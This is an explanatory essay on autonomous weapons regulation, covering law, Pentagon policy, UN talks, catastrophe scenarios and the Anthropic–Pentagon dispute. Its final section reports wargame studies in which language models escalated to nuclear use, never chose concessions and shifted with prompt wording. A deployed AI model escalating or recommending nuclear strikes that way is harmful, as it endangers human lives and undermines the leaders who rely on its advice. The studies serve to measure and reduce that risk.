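Other governments define these weapons differently. In a 2022 paper for the UN talks, China proposed banning a class of "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but the class would include only weapons that, among other things, could not be stopped once started and could evolve by themselves. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, so states would give up very little by banning it, and the ban would achieve very little. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that international forums have no agreed definition, and Just Security,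 a law and policy journal, complains that people routinely confuse the various American terms.

All these definitions also leave out software that recommends targets to people. In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026, a strike on an elementary school in Minab killed an estimated 120 children. Newsweek reported in November that American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, and that the Pentagon had not yet released its findings. These reports describe a failure in how people chose targets, so a treaty on autonomous weapons would probably not have applied. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, proposes treating the whole chain from sensor to strike as a weapon system. That would cover software that recommends targets, but it would also extend the treaty to most military software,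 making it much harder to agree on.

### What armies were using in 2025 and 2026

Most autonomous weapons in service attack missiles, radars or warships, according to the ICRC. Armies mostly use them where there are no civilians, or where fences and other measures keep civilians out. Many are fixed in place, and in almost all cases a person watches in real time and can intervene. Mines are the main exception. The ICRC thinks these limits are weakening as armies develop swarms, build AI into targeting and buy loitering munitions that can search for a wider range of targets.

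The pressure to make weapons autonomous is strongest in Ukraine. *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, attributes about 70% of Russian casualties to drones. Most attack drones depend on a radio link to a pilot, which the enemy tries to jam. A drone that can finish its attack without the link is much more useful, and one that can also find its own target needs no link at all. Adding that second ability may require only a software change in the same airframe.

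Reports disagree on whether anyone has taken that step against people. In August 2026 Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's arms unit, told Al-Monitor (2026) that autonomous weapons were already in use on the battlefield, but the same report said experts knew of no confirmed use of fully autonomous weapons to target humans directly. In November, WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) reported that the AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine and Gaza were still under remote human control, though some experts thought that weapons able to decide to kill were only months away. Activists told the Associated Press, in a report the Los Angeles Times ran as *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), that armed drones able to strike independently had already been deployed in some instances. The disagreement is partly about definitions, since Gisel's includes guns that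 shoot down missiles, and partly the result of poor evidence.

That evidence will probably stay poor. Neither video of a strike nor the wreckage shows whether a pilot approved it. Armies have reasons to conceal what their weapons can do, and manufacturers have reasons to exaggerate it. The best-known case is from Libya, where a UN panel of experts reported in 2021 that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had hunted down retreating fighters and that their programming let them attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not show that the drones had been in that mode at the time, or that they had killed anyone in it, and the question is still unsettled five years later.

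American policy has been moving toward more autonomy. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 without announcing it. The doctrine foresees moving from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and says that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems. It also acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and the need for ethical guidelines, but does not supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The official was describing current practice, so this does not contradict the doctrine's account of what may come.

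### How far a rule can still come in advance

Guns that shoot down missiles and munitions that seek out radars have been in use for decades, so it is too late to regulate them in advance. A treaty could still require armies to use them as carefully as they mostly do now.

A rule on autonomous weapons that search for and attack people could still come before they are a normal part of war, though perhaps only just. If the experts are right that nobody has confirmed such an attack, these weapons may have been tested and perhaps used, but they are not yet in routine use. Large numbers of autonomous weapons searching wide areas are further off, and so is any catastrophe they might cause, for instance by escalating a crisis faster than people could respond. A rule made now would come after the technology was developed but before any such catastrophe.

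The time left may be short. On September 30, 2026, the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the use of drones and robots across the armed forces. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command is due to begin operating by October 1, 2027. Most of its drones may well have pilots, and a permanent command needs legislation. But the Pentagon planned to instruct the services on robotics career fields by December 4, 2026. Collingridge warned that a technology becomes hard to control once people's livelihoods depend on it, and military careers are among those livelihoods.

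### The law that already applies

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to autonomous weapons as it does to other weapons, and the parties to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) reaffirmed this in 2019. Three principles of humanitarian law matter most. Distinction requires attackers to tell fighters and military objects apart from civilians and their property. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to do everything feasible to check the target, to keep civilian harm low, and to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

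These duties fall on people. An artillery officer can consider a particular building at a particular time, but the user of an autonomous weapon has to judge beforehand every strike it might make, anywhere in its area and at any time until it stops. The ICRC therefore holds, though others disagree, that an attack begins when a person activates the weapon, just as several rules on mines apply from the moment a soldier lays one. If an attack began only when the weapon struck, the duty to judge would arise when nobody was making a decision.

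A weapon that searches a larger area or runs for longer is more likely to attack a civilian vehicle by mistake, because it will usually detect more of them. Suppose a weapon misidentifies 1 in 1,000 of the civilian vehicles it detects as military, and that these errors are independent. On a desert road with 20 civilian vehicles, the chance that it attacks at least one of them is about 2%. Near a town where it detects 2,000, the chance is about 86%. A commander might lawfully use the same weapon in the first case but not in the second.

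Even perfect recognition would not solve every problem, because a target's legal status can change. A missile launcher is a military objective by its nature, but a civilian bus is one only while it carries soldiers. People are even harder to classify, because soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender are protected from attack, and so are civilians unless they are taking a direct part in the fighting. Georgia Haines, a legal adviser with the Red Cross, told WGCU that machines don't pick up the signals in a situation the way a human does. A soldier who sees a man limping with his hands half raised has at least some idea that he may be wounded or trying to surrender.

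The law also bans weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, which cannot be aimed at a specific military objective or whose effects cannot be limited. The ICRC argues that this already rules out some autonomous weapons, because a user who cannot understand, predict or explain what a system will do does not know what it will hit. The ICRC considers this likely of weapons whose software keeps learning after activation, and of some swarms, whose drones respond to one another in ways that nobody planned. The argument is convincing for those cases. It is weaker for a neural network that engineers train, freeze and then test thousands of times, because a commander can know how often it errs without being able to say why. To apply the law, a commander most needs a reliable forecast of the weapon's effects, and an explanation is one way of getting it.

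Article 36 of a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to review whether using a new weapon would be illegal under any of these rules in some or all circumstances. The United States never ratified the addition but carries out such reviews under its own policy. States review their own weapons and seldom publish the results, so outsiders can't tell how strict the reviews are. The ICRC says a state has to review a weapon again if machine learning changes how it picks targets, so a system that learns continually could need to be reviewed indefinitely.

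The speed of legal reviews is also a problem. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* reproduces an announcement of a Pentagon memorandum that cuts legal reviews of counter-drone weapons to about 10 days once reviewers have the information they need. (The administration now calls the department the Department of War.) Officials who approve these weapons must treat delay as an operational risk. Ten days may be enough to review a weapon that shoots at drones, which is close to the safest use of autonomy, but it would hardly be enough to read the test results for a system that targets people in a town.

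### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense first issued its directive in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Its central requirement is that weapons allow people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In one case "appropriate" may mean approving every shot, and in another it may mean deciding to switch on a defensive gun and let it fire. American officials have long preferred "judgment" to "control", because a person can use judgment when activating a weapon without controlling it afterwards.

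The directive requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development begins and again before the armed forces receive them. They check whether realistic tests show that the weapon will work as intended against an enemy trying to confuse it, and whether it will stop or ask for instructions if it cannot finish its task within the set time and area. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. According to *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), commanders and operators must also take appropriate care and follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement.

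The directive does not ban weapons that operate without a human in the loop, though it is often mistaken for such a ban. A US official told Breaking Defense (2023) that it does not prohibit any particular weapon system. The deputy secretary can also waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. Because the directive is the department's own policy, the department can rewrite it without Congress. CSIS reports that a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. It is not clear whether the Pentagon met the early September deadline, so a version newer than the 2023 one may exist.

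Yearly revision is sensible for a technology that changes this fast, and it resembles the adjustable limits that economists recommend for AI. But officials loosened the genetic engineering guidelines after experiments had shown that the danger was small, whereas the memorandum requires its reviews to keep pace with what AI can do rather than with evidence about its safety.

### Prohibit two kinds and restrict the rest

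Since 2021 the ICRC has called for a two-part treaty, and many governments now support some version of it. The first part would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose functioning and effects the user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It would also ban autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly.

The second part would allow all other autonomous weapons, with restrictions. They could attack only things that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. Users would have to limit the area, the duration and the number of strikes, and operate only where there are no civilians or civilian objects. A person would have to supervise the weapon and be able to switch it off in time, as far as feasible. Where that isn't feasible, the weapon would have to destroy or disable itself.

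Mines are the precedent for separate rules on weapons that target people. Governments first tried restrictions such as fencing and time limits but found them too weak, and in 1997 most of them banned mines set off by a person while leaving anti-vehicle mines legal. The ICRC also worries that after a war, police could use a weapon that hunts people, and criminals or armed groups could get hold of one. WGCU adds that someone could in theory program a swarm to kill everybody wearing a red sweater, or everybody who speaks a certain language.

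The ban on targeting people would constrain armies in practice, because much of the fighting in Ukraine consists of drones attacking small groups of infantry, and the ban would forbid full autonomy in those attacks. The restriction to things that are military by nature would also rule out some useful targets, because armies move supplies in ordinary vans as well as in military trucks. Under the proposal, a drone could still fly itself and follow a target that a pilot had chosen, even after the enemy had jammed the link. Ships could still shoot down missiles automatically.

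The CCW's group of governmental experts has been working on a text since 2024. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) welcomed the group's July draft as a good basis for negotiations. The draft would prohibit using a lethal autonomous weapon when its effects cannot be anticipated and limited as the law requires. It also calls for realistic testing throughout the weapon's life and for "human judgement and control", a phrase that looks like a compromise with the Americans. But it does not ban weapons that target people, and the group dropped an earlier provision that restricted targets to things that are military by nature. The ICRC wants both the ban and the restriction in any treaty. Without them, the draft mostly spells out what the law already requires.

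An agreed text would still have some value. States disagree about what existing law implies for these weapons, and the text would give engineers and military lawyers a common standard. It would do much less to stop a government that was sure its own weapon already complied.

### The talks in Geneva

In 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the ICRC called on states to finish negotiating a binding treaty by 2026. They repeated the call in August 2026, saying that "the risks have intensified" (ABC News, *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*). By then, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, over 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text.

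In October the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution on the subject. The ICRC says that 163 states used it to call for negotiating an instrument, which could be a treaty or a softer agreement. It also says that 164 states supported the first General Assembly resolution on these weapons, in 2023. Support has held steady while the request has become more specific. But such resolutions pass by majority vote and are not binding.

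The CCW's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Their review conference, held every five years, ran in Geneva from November 16 until early on November 21. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. The conference instead gave the group of experts a new mandate for 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument, and to recommend in 2028 what legal form it should take. The mandate does not guarantee a binding protocol, but Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters that the path to one "is still open; it's not closed", as Anews reported.

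News accounts differ about who stopped the stronger version. Before the conference, the United States, Russia and Israel had indicated they would oppose binding rules, and the United States had proposed taking five years to draft non-binding guidelines. Afterwards, activists told the Associated Press that the United States and Russia had blocked stronger language, and advocacy groups complained most about Russia. Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which relies on the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports that both countries opposed a binding agreement. It also quotes the conference president as saying that some delegations, which he did not name, objected to the word "negotiate". Many of the discussions excluded observers, so outsiders know each government's general position much better than what it said in the room.

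According to Anews, the opponents' main legal argument is that existing humanitarian law is adequate. Their military argument is that limits would slow military innovation just when cheap drones are replacing expensive equipment, and would slow it most in the countries that obey them. The Associated Press reports that Russia, the United States and other leading developers want more freedom to build such weapons, and the Pentagon cites its rivals' advances in its doctrine as a reason it may need full autonomy.

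Supporters answer that waiting also carries risks. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, urges governments to act before these weapons become established in military practice. The dangers it lists include unlawful killings, biased algorithms and the difficulty of holding anyone responsible. Guterres has said that letting machines kill autonomously would cross a moral red line.

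The objection about innovation is partly right, because a ban on weapons that hunt people would end some military research, as intended. But studies of earlier rules suggest that the effect on innovation depends a lot on whether a limit leaves engineers something useful to work on. The two-part proposal would still let them develop drone defences, navigation that survives jamming, and weapons that attack tanks and radars. The objection that countries that obey the rules would suffer most is more serious, since nobody can easily check from outside which software a drone is running.

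The timetable favors the opponents. If the experts recommend a protocol in 2028, states would still have to agree on it and ratify it, and by then the new American command should have been running for a year. Frederico Meyer, Brazil's ambassador, said in Geneva that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy." Countries that lose patience could take the matter to the General Assembly, or negotiate a treaty among themselves, as others did on landmines. The rules would be stronger, but the main military powers probably wouldn't join.

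### What Washington and Beijing have said

China and the United States matter more than most parties to the CCW because they lead in the underlying technology. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, Voice of America reported. No written statement from the talks contains that agreement. China's account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", which could refer to almost anything.

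The promise is vague, even if both sides meant it. A commander who activates a swarm is involved in a military decision, so the understanding might permit every weapon in the table above. Two years earlier, Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That agreement covered much less, but both governments put it in writing, and it is fairly clear what would break it. The new understanding is still useful because it gives diplomats a starting point for a definite rule.

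### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Companies can also set limits by refusing to sell. In early 2026 the Pentagon asked its AI suppliers to permit any lawful use of their models. Anthropic, whose Claude model the military was already using for classified work, accepted most uses but insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that today's models were not reliable enough to run such weapons. He did not rule them out for the future, and he supported the partly autonomous weapons used in Ukraine.

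The Pentagon replied that it did not intend to use AI for either purpose, but that a supplier should not decide which lawful uses to allow. In late February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military supply chain, a label meant mainly for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued in March. Later that month a federal judge in California temporarily blocked much of the government's action, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related order.

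Each side had a point. An elected government should be able to decide how it defends the country, and it would be strange for a software contract to settle the rules of war. But a company may reasonably refuse to sell a product for a job it thinks the product will do badly, especially when the mistakes would kill people. If the department really had no wish to use the models in this way, the exception would have barely restricted it for the time being, but it wanted to be free to change its mind.

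One company's refusal is also a weak limit if a competitor will take its place, as in the racing models. Within hours of the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work. It said the contract barred the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control. That protection depends on what the policy requires, and three months later the president ordered the Pentagon to update the policy.

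## How could autonomous weapons cause a catastrophe?

Anthropic refused to let its models run fully autonomous weapons because it thought the models were not reliable enough. Unreliable weapons kill the wrong people, but that alone does not make a catastrophe, because an army can withdraw a bad weapon after its first few mistakes. The first two of the five conditions for setting limits in advance require a credible chain of events that leads from autonomous weapons to harm that is vast and hard to reverse.

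People who fear autonomous weapons describe five main ways these weapons could cause a catastrophe. Opposing machines could escalate a clash faster than anyone could stop it. The same fault could occur in thousands of identical weapons. A few people could kill a great many others without soldiers. Armed groups could get hold of the weapons. Governments could add autonomy to their nuclear forces or to the systems that warn of a nuclear attack.

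### The moral objection is a separate argument

Many people oppose autonomous weapons because they think a machine should never decide to kill a person. In their view, a human ought to weigh that decision and answer for it. Guterres's moral red line is an objection of this kind, which has nothing to do with catastrophe.

Autonomous weapons could cause a catastrophe even if they never decided to kill anyone. If two countries deployed thousands of them to attack only each other's drones, a clash between them might still start a war. The moral objection to letting machines decide to kill people is a separate concern. It would apply in full if an army used one autonomous weapon once and it correctly attacked one enemy soldier, although there would be no danger of catastrophe.

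The argument from catastrophe and the moral objection also call for different replies. Evidence that a catastrophe is very unlikely weakens the argument from catastrophe but not the moral objection. People who reject the moral objection point out that soldiers kill out of fear and revenge, which machines do not feel. Error rates and war games cannot settle that dispute, because it is about what people owe one another in war.

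### Escalation at machine speed

On May 6, 2010, an investment fund's automated program began selling about $4.1 billion of stock-index futures. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and resold them, often to one another, and within minutes the Dow Jones index was down nearly 1,000 points on the day. Then the futures exchange's software paused trading for five seconds. Buyers returned, and prices recovered most of the loss within about half an hour. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices.

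Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, compare this "flash crash" with what might happen between opposing autonomous weapons. Military writers call the result a "flash war", a term also used in CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*. A flash war starts when rival countries have put many autonomous systems close together during a crisis and one system misreads something. The other side's machines respond automatically, and the exchange grows before anyone can step in. The two governments then continue the fighting. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, give the example of a border patrol system that mistakes warning shots for an attack and returns fire.

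During the crash, every futures trade passed through one exchange, which could stop everyone at once, and the exchanges could later undo the worst trades. Opposing armies have no shared system that could stop them both. An army that paused alone would risk losing its forces, and nobody can undo a missile strike. But physical limits could slow or contain an escalation, since a drone takes minutes or hours to reach its target and armies run out of ammunition.

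Whether a clash grows depends on how heavily the machines respond, as well as how fast. Suppose each side's systems take ten seconds to answer an attack. If each response is one and a half times as heavy as the attack before it, and the ammunition lasts, one shot grows to a volley of about 190,000 in five minutes. If each response is only nine-tenths as heavy, the clash dies out after about ten shots in total.

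People can try to supervise exchanges between autonomous weapons, but they have less and less time to do so. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (2018) discusses the argument that human operators will become a liability once a battle requires reactions faster than theirs. Automatic guns on ships already react faster than a sailor could, but they defend a small space, so an error rarely spreads. The danger grows if armies give the same freedom to weapons that can attack the other side's territory.

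RAND, a research institute that does much of its work for the American military, tested the idea in a war game and described it in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). In the scenario, China dominated East Asia, and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to counterbalance its power. All four countries had autonomous systems. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research organization, has published an account of the game's moves.

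The United States began with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from China's central AI system. Japan and the United States then held exercises with their ships' missile defenses set to fully autonomous, and China only watched. China next sent a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port on its AI's instructions, which baffled the Americans. When that failed, China began unrestricted submarine operations and sank an unmanned Japanese cargo ship. The allies sent forces to hunt the submarines, and China shot down their unmanned aircraft. Japan and the United States then sank a Chinese submarine with a crew aboard, and China responded with a full-scale missile attack on their fleets. The allied ships withdrew out of range, and China declared victory.

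The first human deaths "really raised the temperature," Yuna Wong, who led the study, said in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). She had speculated that robots might instead destroy one another without anyone caring. The study concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. It found escalation least likely when people make the decisions and machines do the fighting, roughly as Japan and the United States played, and most likely when machines decide and people are in the line of fire, which was closer to China's arrangement.

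RAND called the work exploratory, and it was one game with one group of players, so it cannot show how often such a crisis would get out of hand. It does show a plausible way this could happen. People may attack an unmanned ship more readily because nobody dies, and then find that the other side's response puts lives at risk. However, the first deaths resulted from a human decision, when the allies sank the submarine because they considered China's behavior unacceptable.

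Replacing crews with machines can also make it easier for leaders to avoid escalation, as it did for President Trump in June 2019. After Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone, he approved strikes in return and then called them off, saying that killing about 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

The least likely step in this scenario is therefore the last one, where governments continue a war that their machines began by accident. It could still happen, because a government that has lost hundreds of people in ten minutes may not believe it was an accident, or may believe it but be unable to say so.

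In the most extreme version, governments can no longer choose whether to fight. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which countries guard their borders with tens of millions of drones and hand almost all control to AI. Leaders show toughness by programming harsher responses, until one border violation sets off the next and a world war kills nearly everyone. This scenario is much less credible because it requires many governments to give up the ability to switch off their own armies. The death toll is also hard to believe, since 100 million drones would have to kill an average of 80 people each to kill all eight billion of us.

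A machine-speed clash between autonomous weapons could plausibly start a war, and it would become a catastrophe if it drew in major powers, especially nuclear ones.

### One fault in thousands of weapons

Another danger is that a faulty autonomous weapon will keep making the same mistake until it runs out of targets or ammunition, or until someone stops it. Every other weapon with the same software is likely to make that mistake in the same circumstances. When a soldier fires at the wrong target, the soldier or somebody else usually notices, and the next soldier may judge better. Paul Scharre, a former American soldier who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's first directive on autonomy, described this danger in a 2016 report for the Center for a New American Security.

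A fault shared by many autonomous weapons can cause a catastrophe even if each weapon rarely fails. Suppose an army launches 10,000 drones, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of attacking its own side. If the errors are independent, about ten drones will attack their own side, and the number will almost never exceed 25. If the errors all come from one shared fault, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that all 10,000 will do so and otherwise none will. The average is ten in both cases, but only the shared fault could make enough drones fail at once to destroy the army.

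Testing may miss such a fault. Colijn and Podar (2025) explain in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* that engineers usually split one collection of data at random, train the software on one part and test it on the other. The test then shows how well the software handles situations like those in its training data, but it is a poor guide to how the software will perform in a war where the enemy has changed its uniforms or moved to another landscape. Simmons-Edler and colleagues add that engineers can make this worse by repeatedly adjusting a weapon to suit the place where they test it. A system trained on many landscapes but tested only in temperate Europe might then fail in East Asia.

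These are good reasons to expect errors, but not measurements of them. Colijn and Podar illustrate their risks with invented scenarios, such as a weapon that learns to attack fireworks because its task is to reduce the sound of gunfire. Simmons-Edler and colleagues cite a trade report that Russia had launched more than 2,800 Lancet drones with a hit rate of 77.7%. That figure does not show how often software rather than a pilot picked the target, or what the drones hit when they missed.

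The best-documented errors come from an older system, the American Patriot. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries mistook a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 for missiles and shot them down, killing three airmen. The Pentagon's Defense Science Board pointed out that the batteries had possibly millions of chances to observe friendly aircraft, so even a very rare fault could be fatal. The army knew about both incidents almost at once and could change how it used the system. Human supervision of the batteries did not prevent the deaths, though it helped to keep them few.

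The least plausible part of this scenario is that nobody stops the weapons after the first errors. It becomes more plausible if the enemy is jamming the radio, because a commander who cannot guide a drone by radio cannot call it back either. An enemy who discovered the fault could also trigger it deliberately. Even so, the number of weapons in the air and how long they can fly limit the harm. The likely result is a military disaster or a massacre. The harm would be vast only if the fleet were enormous, or if the attack looked deliberate and started a larger war.

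### Killing without soldiers

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued that autonomous weapons can become weapons of mass destruction because whoever owns them can launch as many as they want. Flying a thousand drones remotely takes something like a thousand pilots, whereas one person could launch a thousand autonomous drones.

Russell and the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, dramatized this risk in *Slaughterbots*, an eight-minute film from November 2017. In the film, palm-sized drones find people by facial recognition and kill them with a small explosive charge to the head. A salesman claims that a $25 million order could kill half a city. Unknown attackers then use the drones against politicians and student activists. The film drew more than two million views, and campaigners showed it at the CCW talks in Geneva.

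In 2018 a Swiss government center fired a three-gram shaped charge at a model of a head and concluded that a victim would be very unlikely to survive. The claim that $25 million would buy enough drones armed with such charges to kill half a city is more doubtful. Small attack drones in Ukraine cost around $500 each, so $25 million would buy 50,000 of them, too few to kill half of a city of a million people even if each one killed a person. At $50 each, it would buy 500,000, just enough if none failed.

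Small drones also fly for only minutes, so someone has to carry them close to the victims. In June 2025, Ukraine hid 117 drones in trucks and launched them near Russian air bases far behind the front. Moving hundreds of thousands undetected would be much harder.

Scharre objected in December 2017 that every military technology has a countermeasure. He thought chicken wire could stop the drones in the film, and that layered defenses would stop larger ones that blast through walls. The American military was already working on ways to shoot down and jam small drones. Russell and three colleagues replied the next month that they and many other experts still thought the weapons could plausibly be scaled up to cause mass destruction.

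Evidence from the war in Ukraine is mixed on how well defenses work against drones. Both armies hang nets over roads and jam radio links, which saves lives, but drones still cause most of the casualties. Soldiers also expect attacks and have equipment to defend against them, while people in a city mostly do not. Indiscriminate killing would not require facial recognition, and jamming radio links would not work against a drone that does not use one.

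The hardest part of causing a catastrophe with autonomous weapons would be getting enough drones past defenses to enough people. A small group probably could not do this, but a state could, since Ukraine already builds millions of drones a year. However, states have long been able to destroy cities with bombs.

Autonomous drones could let a government commit mass murder without recruiting many willing killers. By most estimates, well over 100,000 people took part in the Rwandan genocide of 1994, which killed several hundred thousand. A government with enough autonomous drones might need only a few hundred technicians, none of whom would have to face the victims. The drones could also pick out people by appearance and leave everything else intact. The government would still need to control the territory and have lists of its victims or some other way to recognize them. No government has tried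 this, but each step uses technology that already exists in some form, so such an attack is plausible, at least against a population that cannot defend itself.

### Weapons in the hands of armed groups

Software is easy to copy, unlike plutonium, and the small drones that carry it are sold commercially. A group that obtained a working targeting program could put it on as many drones as it could afford. In his reply to Russell, Scharre himself said that a ban would not stop terrorists from building crude robotic weapons.

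The autonomous weapons an armed group could build are still mostly a local danger. The group might use them to assassinate a minister, attack a stadium or close an airport. These would be terrible crimes, but a country would recover from them. The group could cause a catastrophe only if it obtained a very large number of weapons or provoked a war between states, and both are unlikely.

The second possibility, that an attack of unknown origin starts a war, is more plausible because an autonomous drone has no pilot to capture and no radio signal to trace. In September 2019, drones and missiles hit oil plants at Abqaiq and Khurais in Saudi Arabia and temporarily cut the country's oil output by about half. The Houthi movement in Yemen claimed responsibility, while the United States and Saudi Arabia blamed Iran. No war followed, but if two nuclear powers were already close to fighting, an attack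 that nobody could trace might be enough to start one.

### Autonomy close to nuclear weapons

In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five, and he reported the warning as a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered it.

Governments could make a catastrophe more likely by removing people like Petrov from launch decisions, or by giving them less time and more confidence in the machine. Suppose a sensor reports an attack that is not happening, software treats it as real, and leaders think they have only a few minutes to decide before their own missiles are destroyed. If they trust the software, they launch. The person at the end of this process is the most likely to stop it, because they may refuse to act on the warning,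 as Petrov in effect did.

Governments have some reasons to weaken that link. A country that fears losing its missiles in a first strike may want to automate its response so that the enemy knows retaliation is certain. Non-nuclear autonomous weapons could add to this fear. If swarms of drones became good at finding submarines or mobile launchers, countries that depend on those submarines or launchers might decide they had to fire early.

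Russia has designed one nuclear weapon that depends on autonomy, an underwater drone called Status-6. Presumably in retaliation, it would leave a submarine in the Russian Arctic, cross the ocean at perhaps 100 kilometers an hour and evade defenses on its way to the American coast (RAND, 2020). A crossing of 7,000 kilometers would take almost three days, and because radio works poorly under water, Russia might be unable to recall the drone if the war ended in the meantime.

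*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. These pledges do not prevent software from preparing the assessments and options that leaders see before deciding, which is a reason to study how such software behaves.

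This chain leads most directly to a catastrophe. The harm would be as large and irreversible as any that people can now cause, and each step has either happened or nearly happened. The chain also depends less than the others on the kinds of weapons diplomats are discussing in Geneva. A rule about drones that attack people, for example, would not cover a faulty early-warning system.

### How language models behave in simulated crises

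Researchers have tested large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, by asking them to lead or advise countries in imaginary crises. The results apply mainly to software that advises commanders, and much less to a drone that searches for radars.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment in which eight copies of a model each controlled one of eight countries for 14 simulated days. Each day the copies chose from 27 actions, ranging from diplomatic visits to nuclear strikes. All five models tested escalated in some form, often suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. It found that the models' choices could be more aggressive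 than the experts' and depended heavily on details of the scenario.

Those models are long out of date, but the worry remains with newer ones. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set three models against each other in 21 simulated nuclear crises totaling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides simultaneously chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The table shows the share of each model's games in which it went past each of four escalation levels.

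| Model | Nuclear signaling | Use of tactical nuclear weapons | Threat of strategic strikes | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The models also had eight ways to concede, from a minimal concession to complete surrender, and never chose any of them. The 14% figure for GPT-5.2 needs a caveat because the game sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one to simulate an accident. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars began with such a replacement, though the model had already chosen very severe actions.

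Small changes to a game can greatly alter its outcome. When Payne's scenarios had no deadline, GPT-5.2 rarely went beyond posturing and lost every game. With a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game and won three quarters of them. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) simulated a border crisis in which the AI players chose their own goals and avoided war, even after one side received extra nuclear weapons. When told to settle the dispute on its own terms, that side used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson did only a few runs, and they also let players make any move instead of picking from a list, so they do not know which difference from Payne's design mattered.

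The language a model works in can also affect whether it chooses a nuclear strike. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models a board game in which a nuclear strike guaranteed victory and the other side could not retaliate. In a version where its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs in English and none in Japanese. When Touchent kept the prompt in English but told the model to reason in Japanese instead of English, the launch rate fell from 93% to 37%. Five of the nine models, though, launched most of the time in every language.

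Some researchers find this sensitivity encouraging. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of Rivera's experiment with one small model. Prompting the model to consider de-escalation before it acted cut its average escalation score by 57%, and lowering the setting that controls how random its answers are cut the score by 48%. They concluded that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results show that careful users can reduce the danger. But if fewer than 50 extra words can reduce a model's escalation, a few careless ones, such as an instruction to win, may increase it.

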